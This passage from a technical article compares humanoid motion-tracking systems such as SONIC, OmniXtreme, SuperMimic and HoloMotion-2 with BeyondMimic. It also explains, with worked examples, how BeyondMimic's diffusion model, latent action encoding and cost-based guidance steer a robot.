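The developers also compared *SONIC* with BeyondMimic. They used BeyondMimic's public code to train one shared network on LAFAN1, then tested both in the MuJoCo simulator, along with Any2Track, another tracker trained on LAFAN1:

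| Test motions | SONIC | BeyondMimic, shared network | Any2Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,016 clips of new kinds of movement | 98.5% | 82.0% | 61.6% |
| 9,395 new performances of familiar kinds | 99.2% | 85.4% | 69.4% |
| 68,326 motions from the PHUMA dataset | 97.2% | 73.8% | 78.5% |

This comparison is little evidence of which method is better, because SONIC had about 250 times as much training data and the retrained BeyondMimic network was doing a job that BeyondMimic's designers had given to separate networks. SONIC's developers acknowledge the difference in data. Completing 82% of clips with unfamiliar kinds of movement is a respectable result for a network trained on about two and a half hours of motion.

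### OmniXtreme: train experts first

In OmniXtreme, Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at Unitree, use BeyondMimic's method to train one expert per motion rather than training on all motions at once. They then train a larger network to reproduce the experts' commands. This network generates each command by *flow matching*, which starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps, much as a diffusion model does. The team chose flow matching because performance kept improving as the network grew, while ordinary networks gained less from extra size. The small correction network described earlier then adapts the commands to the limits of real motors.

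The training library combined LAFAN1 with about 60 extreme motions, including handstand walks, backspins and a Webster flip (a forward somersault from one leg). It also included two consecutive cartwheels from the LAFAN1 dance that BeyondMimic had failed to learn with uniform sampling. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of training a shared network, with the same data and networks of similar capacity, and measured success in simulation:

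| Training method | Whole library | Extreme motions | Unseen motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on everything at once | 83.0% | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| Copying experts, ordinary network | 94.9% | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Copying experts, flow matching | 97.2% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| The same, with corrections | 98.5% | 95.6% | 89.5% |

The top row shows BeyondMimic's reinforcement learning applied to a shared network. Across the whole library, using experts adds 12 percentage points to that baseline, which is most of the improvement. Flow matching then adds about 2 points, and 6 on the extreme motions. On unseen motions, copying the experts with an ordinary network hardly helps. The corrections add little in simulation, but the real robot needed them for acrobatics.

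OmniXtreme has the best evidence of reliability on hardware for extreme moves. Its single network was tested on 24 motions on a real G1, and 143 of 157 attempts (91%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if nobody had to intervene and no safety system stopped the robot. The robot completed 53 of 55 flips, 31 of 35 handsprings, 28 of 30 martial-arts moves, 19 of 22 breakdancing attempts and 12 of 15 other acrobatics. Liao and colleagues gave no comparable count in August 2025, so it's unclear whether OmniXtreme's network is more or less reliable than BeyondMimic's separate ones.

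### SuperMimic: learn the physics once

PPO learns by trial and error and treats the simulator as a black box. SuperMimic instead learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state, its command and physical properties such as friction. Because the world model is a neural network, SuperMimic can calculate exactly how a small change in any command would affect the predicted reward.

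For example, suppose a joint's position after each step is 0.9 times its old position plus half the command:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.9\,s_t + 0.5\,a_t$$

The reward is $-(s-1)^2$, so the joint should move to 1. If the joint starts at 0 and the next two commands are 0, raising the first command by 0.01 adds about 0.010 to the reward after one step and 0.009 after two. The calculation directly gives the direction to change the command and the resulting gain in reward, which PPO would have to estimate from many noisy attempts.

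*SuperMimic* repeats three steps:

1. The current policy controls 4,096 simulated robots per GPU, and the software stores what happens.
2. The world model trains on these records, predicting eight control steps ahead at a time.
3. The policy practises inside the world model for 32 steps (0.64 seconds), and the software adjusts it using the calculated effects of its commands.

In the last step, the policy maximises

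$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{31}\gamma^t\,\hat r_{t+1} + \gamma^{32}\,V(\hat s_{32})$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $V$ is a critic's estimate of the reward after the 32 steps. (The full formula also reduces later rewards when the model predicts a fall.) The critic lets the policy prepare for events beyond the 0.64 seconds. In a simulated test, the robot recovered its balance within 2.4 seconds after pushes of up to 4 metres per second. A policy trained without a critic kept stumbling even after a push of 0.5 metres per second.

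The world model suits large libraries because the same body performs every motion. A walk and a cartwheel need different commands, but the model can learn from both how the robot's joints and contacts behave. Its prediction error stayed about the same as the training data grew from 1 hour to 264. Practising in the model is also more than ten times faster than in the simulator, at the numbers of parallel robots the developers used.

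On the 40 LAFAN1 recordings, SuperMimic reached a normalised return of 0.82 within 1.2 hours on one GPU, while the PPO network described above never exceeded 0.72. This is the closest available comparison with BeyondMimic's training algorithm, because both networks had the same motions, inputs, reward and size. Liao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves to test their newer method against their older settings.

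Their comparison with SONIC on 129,514 motions, mentioned earlier, used SONIC's released network. After three hours on one GPU, SuperMimic had passed SONIC's normalised return of 0.90. SONIC's training took about 21,500 GPU-hours, roughly 7,000 times as many, although SuperMimic's GPU was a faster model and its training library less than half as long. The number of failed motions differed as well:

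| Kind of motion | Number | SONIC failed | SuperMimic failed after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 44 | 44 | 1 |
| Side rolls | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Lying, resting and standing up | 99 | 28 | 8 |
| Broad jumps | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| One dance routine | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 129,317 | 62 | 14 |

SuperMimic needed 9.8 hours on two GPUs to reach zero failures. SONIC's failures fit the pattern of competing motions, since it handles almost all common motions but fails all the flips, which make up 0.03% of the test.

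The comparison's failure criteria favour SuperMimic. A motion counted as failed if the robot exceeded the height and tilt limits used in SuperMimic's own training, while SONIC's usual test has no tilt limit. Both systems had also trained on these motions, so the result shows how completely each learned its library, not how well it handles new motions. The developers showed four motions on a real G1, including a 360-degree flip, but did not report success rates.

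Others soon made this kind of training even faster. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026), released in November, reports learning motion tracking with a world model in under a minute.

### Trackers in November 2026

*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these two approaches. The team, at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, first trains a flow-matching network to copy an existing tracker, then improves the network through a world model, as in SuperMimic. The network can also follow incomplete commands, such as target positions for only the hands, feet and pelvis.

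Training took 979 GPU-hours and used a library of 2,971 hours of motion. The world model mattered more than the size of the library. Training through the world model raised the average success rate over four categories of unseen motion from 48.9% to 76.8%. In a smaller version of the network, ten times as much data for this stage added less than two percentage points.

On HumanTracker, a benchmark of 2,500 motions that were largely absent from the trackers' training data, HoloMotion-2 completed 90.0% and SONIC 89.4%, a difference of about 16 motions. HoloMotion-2 was much more precise, with an average joint error of 3.3 degrees against 7.1 for SONIC. Motions on the ground, such as crawling and rolling, remain unsolved. HoloMotion-2 had the highest success rate on them of all the trackers tested, at 28.7%.

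On a second benchmark, MotionChallenge, HoloMotion-2 was the most precise tracker but not the most reliable. Its average position error was 19.7 millimetres, compared with 33.5 for SONIC, but it failed on 0.73% of the 129,561 motions, compared with 0.25% for SONIC. SONIC therefore failed on about 320 motions here, but on 179 in SuperMimic's test, which used almost the same set. The rules for counting a failure can nearly double the total, so failure counts from different papers are not comparable.

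Liu and colleagues included neither BeyondMimic nor SuperMimic in these comparisons. Every direct comparison with BeyondMimic described here comes from a team presenting a newer system. These teams tested a shared network trained with BeyondMimic's methods or settings, rather than the separate networks that BeyondMimic was designed to train.

### What later trackers kept

The papers on SONIC, OmniXtreme and SuperMimic all credit BeyondMimic's tracking method as a starting point. They kept the way it defines the task and replaced much of what the policy receives:

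| BeyondMimic's choice | *SONIC* | Wang and colleagues | *SuperMimic* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joints | kept | kept | kept |
| Reward for matching body poses and velocities | similar, with an extra term for head, wrists and ankles | kept | kept |
| A single snapshot of the robot | last 10 steps | last 15 steps | last 10 steps |
| One frame of the reference motion | several future frames | one frame | 10 future frames |
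| One network per recording | shared network | experts, then a shared network | shared network |

Longer inputs make sense for a shared network because a single frame may look the same at the start of a step and at the start of a jump, and a network trained on both needs later frames to distinguish them. A network trained on only one recording can often infer what comes next from the current frame. *Assisted exploration of difficult transitions in humanoid motion tracking* describes general tracking as a problem with conflicting control requirements, partly because of such differences.

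SONIC and SuperMimic also give difficult parts extra practice, SONIC using capped failure rates and SuperMimic using the reward-based rule described earlier.

SuperMimic removed two parts of BeyondMimic's recipe, and its policy still worked on a real robot. The first was the penalty for self-collision. PPO adds random variation to the commands during training, and a policy could earn more reward by pressing two body parts together to suppress the resulting shaking. SuperMimic trains its policy without that variation, so the policy gains nothing by doing this. The second was the random pushes, which SuperMimic dropped because its world model can't predict sudden changes in speed. Both parts were useful for BeyondMimic's way of training, but motion tracking on a real robot doesn't always need them.

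## Merging the skills into one diffusion model

A tracking policy can only follow its own recording. BeyondMimic's second stage trains a diffusion model that needs no recording and generates the robot's next movements from its last few. The model is trained only on data from finished tracking policies, an approach called *distillation*. OmniXtreme also distils many expert policies into one network, but that network still needs a reference motion at every step.

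### How diffusion works

Suppose a robot has to get past a pillar. In half the training examples it passes one metre to the left (+1), and in the other half one metre to the right (−1). An ordinary network trained to minimise its average squared error will output 0, the average of the two, and the robot will walk into the pillar.

A diffusion model can learn both paths. During training, a program takes a number from the data and adds random noise of a known strength (its standard deviation). The network receives the noisy number and the noise strength, and has to estimate the original number. For example, if the noise strength is 2, a noisy value of 0.80 has about a 60% chance of having come from +1 and a 40% chance of having come from −1. The best estimate is therefore 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.20.

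To generate a new number, the program starts from a random value and removes the noise in steps. If it starts at 0.80, the estimate of 0.20 implies that 0.60 of the value is noise. Halving the noise strength removes half of that, which leaves 0.50. The program then asks the network for a new estimate, and so on:

| Noise strength | Current value | Estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
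| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

A run that starts at −0.80 would end at −1. Each run ends on one side of the pillar, and many runs split about equally between the two sides.

### From one number to a trajectory

BeyondMimic's model does this with thousands of numbers at once. It generates a *trajectory*, which alternates between actions $a$ (the commands to the joints) and states $s$ (where the robot's body is and how fast it is moving):

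$$\tau_t = [a_t,\ s_{t+1},\ \dots,\ s_{t+H},\ a_{t+H}]$$

In August 2025 the horizon $H$ was 16 control steps. The model also receives a short history $O_t$, which contains the current state and the four previous states and actions. This history supplies some of the information that a tracker gets from the reference motion. For example, a bent knee may belong to a leg that is swinging forwards or to one that is about to push off, and the previous states and actions help distinguish the two.

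For each training example, the program adds noise of level $k$ to a recorded trajectory $\tau_t$, which gives $\tau_t^k$. The network $x_{0,\theta}$, whose weights are $\theta$, estimates the clean trajectory, and the training algorithm minimises the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(x_{0,\theta}(\tau_t^k, O_t, k),\ \tau_t\bigr)$$

Liao and colleagues use separate noise levels for states and actions. A training example can therefore combine almost clean states with very noisy actions, so the network has to work out the actions from the movement they produced. The loss also ignores actions more than eight steps ahead. This makes sense because the robot needs only the first few actions before the model generates a new trajectory, while the later states indicate where it is heading.

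To generate a movement, the program starts from random numbers and applies this update 20 times:

$$\tau_t^{k-1} = \alpha_k\bigl(\tau_t^k - \gamma_k\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_t^k, O_t, k) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma_k^2 I)\bigr)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the estimated noise, computed from the difference between the noisy trajectory and the network's clean estimate. The constant $\gamma_k$ sets how much of this noise to remove, and $\alpha_k$ rescales the result. The last term adds a little fresh random noise, which the pillar example left out. The constants come from DDPM, a standard diffusion method.

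### Recording the trackers' recoveries

A robot soon falls if its network has learned only from perfect runs of each tracker. The network makes small errors all the time, and on two legs even a small lean grows quickly if nothing corrects it. The training data contains no example of what to do when the robot is five centimetres off, so the next command is likely to be worse and take the robot even further from familiar situations. In *PDP*, C. Karen Liu and colleagues (2024) give this accumulation of errors as the reason simply trained diffusion policies are often unstable on two legs.

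PDP, a method for animating simulated characters, solved the problem by disturbing experts while recording them. It first trains an expert policy for each part of a motion dataset. It then adds noise to the expert's commands before they reach the simulated body, but records the commands without the noise. *PDP* calls the result "noisy-state clean-action" data.

For example, suppose the expert sets a knee's target angle to 0.50 radians and the noise changes it to 0.58. The leg bends too far and the body dips. At the next step, the program records the dipped position and the expert's command for correcting it. The data therefore contains many small mistakes and the expert's corrections, but leaves out the noisy commands, which would teach the network to make those mistakes.

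BeyondMimic follows a similar procedure but also applies domain randomisation while recording, which matters for a physical robot. The model therefore learns from examples in which the same walk needs slightly different commands. Its history may help it distinguish these cases, since the last few states reflect whether a foot has just slipped. In August, Liao and colleagues trained a tracker for each walking motion and built the dataset from the trackers' runs.

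The model still learns only from situations that the trackers got into. *NaP-Control* (2026), a paper on a controller for simulated characters, argues that policies distilled from fixed datasets adapt less well because they never interact with their environment directly. HoloMotion-2 offers some support for this, since its network also began by copying another tracker and became much more reliable on unseen motions after further practice in a world model.

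### Why the model predicts states as well as actions

Many diffusion models for animation generate only states, which describe the figure's motion but include no motor commands. A separate controller then has to make the simulated body follow that motion. *NaP-Control* gives CLoSD as an example of combining a diffusion model with a controller in this way.

But the planned movement may be impossible. Suppose the planner generates a turn at 2 metres per second with a radius of half a metre. The robot needs a sideways acceleration of $2^2/0.5$, or 8 metres per second squared, but on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 its feet start to slide at about 5.9. The controller cannot follow this plan well, and it may never have been trained on a similar movement. Liao and colleagues call this problem the "planning-control gap".

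They also point out that it is hard to choose how often to replan. If the planner starts from scratch 50 times a second, it may keep switching between passing the pillar on the left and on the right, so the robot never commits to either. If it replans every two seconds, the robot may keep walking towards a person who has just stepped into its path. Frequent replanning had worked in simulation by August 2025, but according to Liao and colleagues, no one had validated it in the real world.

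Other developers avoid the gap by generating only actions, which go straight to the motors. DiffuseLoco controls four-legged robots this way and switches smoothly between gaits. BiRoDiff applies the same approach to two-legged robots, and PDP applies it to simulated characters, which follow text instructions and recover from pushes.

But such a policy is hard to direct towards a new goal. A goal like "stop two metres ahead" specifies a place, but each action for the G1 is a list of 29 joint setpoints. Because BeyondMimic's joints are soft, a setpoint isn't the angle that the joint will reach. A program would have to simulate the robot to find out where a series of setpoints would take it, so developers usually have to retrain the policy for each new kind of goal.

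BeyondMimic's trajectories contain both states and actions. The predicted states include the robot's position, which a simple formula can compare with the goal, and the predicted actions can be sent to the motors. Changing the states also changes the actions, because the network removes the noise from both together.

In the pillar example, suppose each path comes with a matching action, so that the training data contains only the pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). With noise of strength 1 and both noisy values at 0, the best estimate is 0 for both the path and the action. Nudging only the noisy path value to 0.5 raises both estimates to 0.46, so the action also moves towards +1. BeyondMimic's steering method, classifier guidance, relies on nudges of this kind.

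Diffuser was the first system to generate states and actions together. It learned from fixed datasets but was not very robust. Decision Diffuser predicts only states and calculates the actions from them, because its developers tried joint generation and found the generated actions unreliable. Diffuse-CLoC then combined joint generation with PDP's way of collecting data, which worked well for simulated characters. In demonstrations by the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, these characters avoid moving obstacles, follow a path with the right hand and fill in the movement between given poses.

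BeyondMimic takes its model and training procedure largely from Diffuse-CLoC, and its data collection from PDP. Huang, Truong and Sreenath worked on both BeyondMimic and Diffuse-CLoC. The new part is getting the method to work on a real humanoid, which tolerates much less error than a simulated character because of its motors, sensors and computing delays.

### Body positions or joint angles

In August 2025, the team compared two ways of describing the robot's state. Both start with nine numbers for the position, speed and orientation of the robot's root, relative to where the robot is now. The first adds the position and velocity of every body, and the second adds the angle and velocity of every joint. For a G1 with 29 joints and 30 bodies (the pelvis and one body per joint), the first takes 189 numbers and the second takes 67.

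Joint angles give a shorter description, which allows a smaller, faster network. They also capture twists that a list of positions can miss, because a forearm can twist about its own length without its centre moving.

Liao and colleagues ran each option 50 times on two tests:

| Test | Success with body positions | Success with joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Walking for 15 seconds while being pushed | 100% | 72% |
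| Following joystick commands | 80% | 0% |

In the simulated walking test, the program changed the robot's speed once a second by a random amount of up to 0.5 metres per second. In the joystick test, the robot had to walk forwards, walk backwards, turn left and turn right, for three seconds each. A run failed if the robot lost its balance or didn't follow the commands.

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors adding up along a chain of joints. Suppose the thigh and shin are each 30 centimetres long, and the network's prediction is off by 2 degrees at each of the pelvis, hip and knee. The pelvis and hip errors each swing the whole leg, moving the foot by 2.1 centimetres, and the knee error adds 1 centimetre. If all three point the same way, the predicted foot is more than 5 centimetres out of place, which could put it in the air instead of on the floor.

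A network that predicts body positions estimates the foot's position directly, so an error at the knee doesn't carry over to the foot. The predicted positions may be slightly inconsistent with each other, for example making the shin a centimetre too long. This does little harm because the robot only carries out the actions and never tries to reproduce the predicted positions.

The walking result is unlikely to be due to luck. The joint-angle model fell in 14 runs and the body-position model in none. If the two models were equally good, the joint-angle model would have all 14 falls in only about one in 50,000 such comparisons. Each run included about 15 pushes, so the joint-angle model fell after roughly 2% of pushes.

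The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The team also counted a fall only if the head dropped below 0.2 metres, which for a robot 1.3 metres tall means lying almost flat on the floor. A robot that sank to its knees and stayed there would have passed the walking test.

The joystick test is harder because the program steers the model while the robot is moving. With joint angles, the robot failed quickly and abruptly even after careful tuning. Liao and colleagues think the joint-angle model was already fragile without steering, and steering pushed it further out of distribution. The zero therefore probably reflects both a worse description of the state and a model that could not tolerate interference.

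### Twenty milliseconds of calculation

The August model is a transformer, a type of network that processes a sequence by relating each element to the others. It has six layers and four attention heads, which each learn different relationships between the elements. It has 19.95 million weights, about 80 times as many as one of the experts that Wang and colleagues trained with BeyondMimic's method.

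The diffusion model also has to run 20 times for each trajectory, once for every denoising step. A tracking policy runs once and takes less than a millisecond on the robot's own processor. The 20 denoising steps together took about 20 milliseconds on a laptop graphics processor outside the robot, an NVIDIA RTX 4060 Mobile.

By the time the model finishes its calculation, the robot is no longer in the state the model started from. To handle this delay, the team ran the model in a separate thread, so the rest of the control software could keep working during the calculation. They also added random delays between observation and command during training.

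The delays matter because a command that was right 20 milliseconds ago may now be wrong. Suppose the robot is tipping forwards and the tracker commands just enough ankle torque to stop it. If the command arrives late, the robot has tipped further and the torque is too small. A tracker trained with delays learns to react a little earlier or more strongly. The diffusion model learns from this tracker's commands, so it needs no separate correction for the delay.

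*NaP-Control* describes slow and sometimes unstable control as a weakness of methods that steer a diffusion model while it runs, including Diffuse-CLoC. BeyondMimic's August figures suggest that speed is manageable on a real robot with the help of an external computer. However, if the model had to produce a new trajectory at every 20-millisecond control step, as the trackers do with their commands, the calculation would take up the whole step.

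These figures apply only to the August version. Frontier's summary of the later preprint gives a prediction horizon of 0.64 seconds, which would be 32 control steps at 50 steps per second or 16 steps at 25. At 50 steps per second, August's 16 steps would cover only 0.32 seconds, so the later model may predict twice as far ahead. The summary doesn't give the later model's size or how long it takes to run.

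### Compressing the actions

The largest change in the November 2025 version is in how the model generates actions. The August model generated joint commands directly. The later one uses a *variational autoencoder*, which 商傳媒 describes as compressing the robot's complicated commands into a more compact form. The diffusion model generates this form, called the latent.

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The *encoder* turns a long list of numbers into a shorter one, and the *decoder* turns the shorter one back into an approximation of the original. Training adjusts both networks to make that approximation as close as possible. Because the shorter list can't hold everything, the networks have to learn regularities in the data.

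A robot that only squats, and whose thigh and shin are the same length, has to bend its knee by twice the hip angle and its ankle by the same angle as the hip to keep its feet flat and directly under its hips. The depth of the squat determines all three joint angles, so an autoencoder can learn to use that one number as its latent.

An error in the latent can therefore disturb the robot's balance less than an error in a single joint angle. Suppose a diffusion model generates the three angles separately and bends the knee by 0.1 radians too much. With a shin of 30 centimetres, the foot ends up 3 centimetres behind the hip, and the robot starts to tip. If the model generates the latent instead and is off by 0.05 radians, the decoder bends the hip by 0.05 too much, the knee by 0.10 and the ankle by 0.05. The knee error is as large as before, but the robot only squats slightly deeper and stays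 balanced.

The word "variational" refers to added randomness. For each action $a$, the encoder outputs a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every number in the latent, and the decoder $D$ receives a random draw $z$ from that range. In its standard form, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{VAE}} = \lVert a - D(z)\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\bigl(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\bigr)$$

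The first term is the error in the restored action. The second is smallest when every centre is 0 and every spread is 1, so it keeps the latents close together and prevents the encoder from shrinking the randomness to nothing. The constant $\beta$ balances the two terms. Because the decoder must restore the action from any nearby value, similar latents come to decode to similar actions. Without the randomness, a latent halfway between two familiar ones could decode to a useless command. A diffusion model rarely produces exactly the right latent, so it benefits from a decoder that tolerates small errors.

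Compression had already helped in animation. In *Executing Your Commands via Motion Diffusion in Latent Space*, Xin Chen and colleagues (2023) compressed human motions with a variational autoencoder, then trained a diffusion model on the compressed motions. They report that this needs much less computation than diffusion on the raw motions and can speed up training. Their model generates movements from text descriptions and doesn't control a physical body, so their results provide little evidence about balance.

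The main evidence for BeyondMimic is a simulated cartwheel test. According to Frontier's summary of the preprint, Liao and colleagues found that the latent diffusion model completed a cartwheel 95% of the time, compared with 5% for a version without the latent encoding.

Frontier's summary doesn't give the number of attempts, but the gap is too wide for luck to be a serious concern. Even if each model had only 20 attempts, with 19 successes against 1, chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million comparisons. It is harder to judge whether the comparison was fair, because the summary doesn't cover the models' relative sizes or how long the team tuned each one. The result would mean less if the version without the latent was smaller or was tuned for less time.

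The August model also generated raw commands and could walk, so the compression may matter mostly for fast, difficult movements. A walking robot that receives a slightly wrong command can correct it with the next step. Halfway through a cartwheel, the robot's weight is on its hands and it can't take a corrective step, so its joints have to work together from the start. The squat example suggests why a latent would help with this, but the cartwheel test doesn't separate the effect of better coordination from the effect of generating fewer numbers.

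Compression can also lose detail. *NaP-Control* argues that controllers based on variational autoencoders often limit a motion's expressiveness and its coherence over time, particularly if they generate one step at a time. BeyondMimic's diffusion model generates many steps together, so its motions are less likely to lose coherence, but they could still lose expressiveness. For example, a small wrist movement contributes little to the error in the restored action, so the autoencoder can drop it even if the dance is hard to recognise without it.

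## Steering the model towards a new task while it runs

On its own, the merged model generates a plausible continuation of what the robot has just been doing. A walking robot keeps walking, but without a set destination. BeyondMimic supplies the goal as a *cost function*, a formula that gives a predicted trajectory a lower number the better it serves the task. While the model removes noise from the trajectory, the software shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. The network's weights stay the same, so a new task needs only a new cost function.

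Researchers call this *classifier guidance*. Early work used it to trade variety for visual quality in generated samples, according to *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026). In image generation, a separately trained network called the classifier estimates how likely a picture is to show, say, a dog, and the program adjusts the picture to raise that estimate. BeyondMimic uses the cost function instead of a classifier.

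### From a cost to a direction

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ according to the model, and let $\tau^*$ stand for the condition that the trajectory is good for the task. The robot needs trajectories that are probable given this condition. Bayes' rule gives their probability:

$$p(\tau \mid \tau^*) = \frac{p(\tau)\,p(\tau^* \mid \tau)}{p(\tau^*)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The denominator is the same for every trajectory, so it disappears from the gradient (the direction of steepest increase):

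$$\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau \mid \tau^*) = \underbrace{\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\tau \log p(\tau^* \mid \tau)}_{\text{task}}$$

The first term on the right, which the diffusion model already provides, points towards trajectories that are more typical of the training data. The second points towards trajectories that are better for the task. To calculate it, Liao and colleagues make the likelihood $p(\tau^* \mid \tau)$ proportional to $\exp(-G(\tau))$, where $G$ is the cost. The logarithm of this likelihood is $-G(\tau)$ plus a constant, so the second term is $-\nabla_\tau G(\tau)$.

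With this choice, each extra unit of cost divides the likelihood by about 2.7. For example, if an ordinary step is 100 times as probable as a lunge under the model, and the lunge's cost is lower by 2, guidance multiplies the lunge's relative probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The ordinary step is then still about 14 times as probable. Guidance therefore favours movements that serve the task, but mostly among those that were already plausible.

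Animation researchers also separate the model of motion from the task. *Optimizing Diffusion Noise Can Serve As Universal Motion Priors* (2024) treats following a path, reaching a target and avoiding obstacles as one kind of problem, using the same general model of plausible motion with a different cost function for each task.

### One guided denoising step

The network estimates a clean value $\hat x$ from a noisy value $x$. At noise strength $\sigma$, the model's own direction is $(\hat x - x)/\sigma^2$. Adding $-\nabla G$ to this direction has the same effect as replacing the network's estimate with

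$$\hat x_{\text{guided}} = \hat x - \sigma^2\,\nabla G(\hat x)$$

Calculating the gradient at the network's estimate is a common approximation. The exact term would account for every clean trajectory that could have produced the noisy one.

In the earlier pillar example, the robot passes either one metre to the left (+1) or one metre to the right (−1), and a run that started at 0.80 ended on the left. Now an operator wants the robot to pass on the right and sets the cost to $G(x) = \tfrac{1}{8}(x+1)^2$, with gradient $\tfrac14(x+1)$. At noise strength 2, the network's estimate is 0.20 and the gradient there is 0.30. Multiplying by $\sigma^2 = 4$ gives a nudge of 1.20, which moves the estimate to −1.00. Halving the noise strength then moves the current value halfway to this estimate, to −0.10. The remaining steps work the same way:

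| Noise strength | Current value | Network's estimate | Estimate with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.71 |
| 0.25 | −0.46 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −1.00 | – | – |

The nudge shrinks from 1.20 in the first step to 0.02 in the third. Guidance determines the side early, while both sides are still plausible, and the network completes the run with little further nudging. If the software had started guiding only at the third step, the run would still have ended on the left.

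BeyondMimic does this for thousands of numbers at once. The August 2025 software automatically calculates the gradient of the cost in each of the 20 denoising steps. The costs depend only on the states, such as the robot's predicted speed, and the actions change along with the states.

### From sensing to action and back

When an operator pushes the joystick, the August system goes through this cycle:

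1. The state estimator and joint encoders supply the robot's position, speed and joint angles, from which the software can calculate where each body is. In the demonstrations with the diffusion model, motion-capture cameras improved the estimate and located waypoints and obstacles.
2. The software adds the new state to the short history and converts the goal to the robot's point of view. For a robot facing east, a waypoint 2 metres to the north is 2 metres to the left.
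3. The model starts from a random trajectory and removes the noise in 20 guided steps.
4. The first action goes to the motor controllers. In the later version, the decoder first restores it from the latent.
5. The robot moves, its sensors supply a new state, and the model generates a new trajectory.

While the model calculates a new trajectory, the robot has to keep moving on commands from an earlier one. The August version of *BeyondMimic* doesn't specify how many actions the robot carries out before it switches to the new trajectory. *UniPhys* (2025), which steers simulated characters with a similar model, predicts 28 steps for most of its tasks, carries out the first 8 and then predicts again. It also mainly refines the near future and leaves the distant future uncertain, which makes sense because new observations will change the later steps.

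At 50 steps per second, 8 steps last 0.16 seconds, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 24 centimetres in that time. Predicting again at every step would reduce this to 3 centimetres but take eight times as much calculation.

A short prediction can also make a character more responsive. *PRIMAL* (2025) generates animated motion half a second at a time and credits this for the character's ability to react to pushes and guidance.

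### The joystick cost

For joystick control, the cost is half the squared gap between the predicted and commanded velocity, summed over the predicted moments:

$$G_{\mathrm{js}}(\tau) = \frac12\sum_{t'=t}^{t+H}\lVert V_{xy,t'} - g_v\rVert^2$$

Here $V_{xy,t'}$ is the horizontal velocity of the robot's root at moment $t'$, $g_v$ is the velocity from the joystick and $H$ is the prediction horizon.

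If the command is 1.0 metre per second forwards and the model predicts 0.6 forwards and 0.3 to the left, the squared gap is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, and the cost at that moment is half of that, 0.125. The August version sums the cost over 17 moments, so the same gap at every moment gives a total of about 2.1. The negative gradient at each moment equals the gap, so guidance pushes the predicted velocity forwards with a strength of 0.4 and to the right with a strength of 0.3, and the push weakens as the prediction approaches the command.

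This formula doesn't specify which way the robot should face. It can obey a command to move left by sidestepping, or by turning and walking forwards, depending on which the model finds more plausible. *UniPhys* specifies the direction as well, using a weighted sum of three terms for each moment:

$$w_1\bigl(\lVert v\rVert - \lVert v_g\rVert\bigr)^2 + w_2(1-\cos\theta_v) + w_3(1-\cos\theta_o)$$

The first term compares the character's speed with the commanded speed. In the other two, $\theta_v$ is the angle between its velocity and the commanded velocity, and $\theta_o$ is the angle between the way it faces and the commanded velocity. A character that moves at the commanded velocity but faces 60 degrees away from it has a cost of $0.5\,w_3$. If it faces 90 degrees away, so that it moves sideways, the cost is $w_3$.

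### The waypoint cost

To walk to a point and stop there, the robot has to hurry at first and slow down later. Liao and colleagues combine both in one formula:

$$G_{\mathrm{wp}}(\tau) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H}\Bigl[(1-e^{-2d})\,\lVert P_{t'} - g_p\rVert^2 + e^{-2d}\,\lVert V_{t'}\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

$P_{t'}$ and $V_{t'}$ are the root's predicted position and velocity, $g_p$ is the waypoint, and $d$ is the distance between the root and the waypoint in metres. The weights shift from position to speed as the robot approaches:

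| Distance | Weight of position error | Weight of speed | Cost of one moment at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.95 |
| 1 m | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 m | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 m | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A robot walking at 1 metre per second has a higher cost at 0.1 metres from the waypoint than at 0.5, because speed has more weight closer to the waypoint. An ordinary gradient would therefore push the robot away. Liao and colleagues avoid this by treating $d$ as a constant when they calculate the gradient. At 0.1 metres, guidance then pulls the position weakly towards the waypoint (0.04) and the speed strongly towards zero (1.64).

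### The obstacle cost

To avoid obstacles, the software builds a *signed distance field*, which gives the distance from any point to the nearest surface and is negative inside an object. It treats each body of the robot as a sphere. If the centre of the hand is 0.58 metres from a wall and its sphere has a radius of 0.08 metres, the clearance $x$ is 0.5 metres. The cost adds up a penalty $B$ for every body at every predicted moment:

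$$B(x,\delta) = \begin{cases} -\ln x & \text{if } x \ge \delta\\[4pt] -\ln\delta + \dfrac12\left[\left(\dfrac{x-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2 - 1\right] & \text{if } x < \delta\end{cases}$$

The constant $\delta$ is the clearance at which the formula changes. With an illustrative value of 0.1 metres, the penalty and the push it produces are:

| Clearance | Penalty | Push away from the surface |
|---|---|---|
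| 1 m | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 m | 2.30 | 10 |
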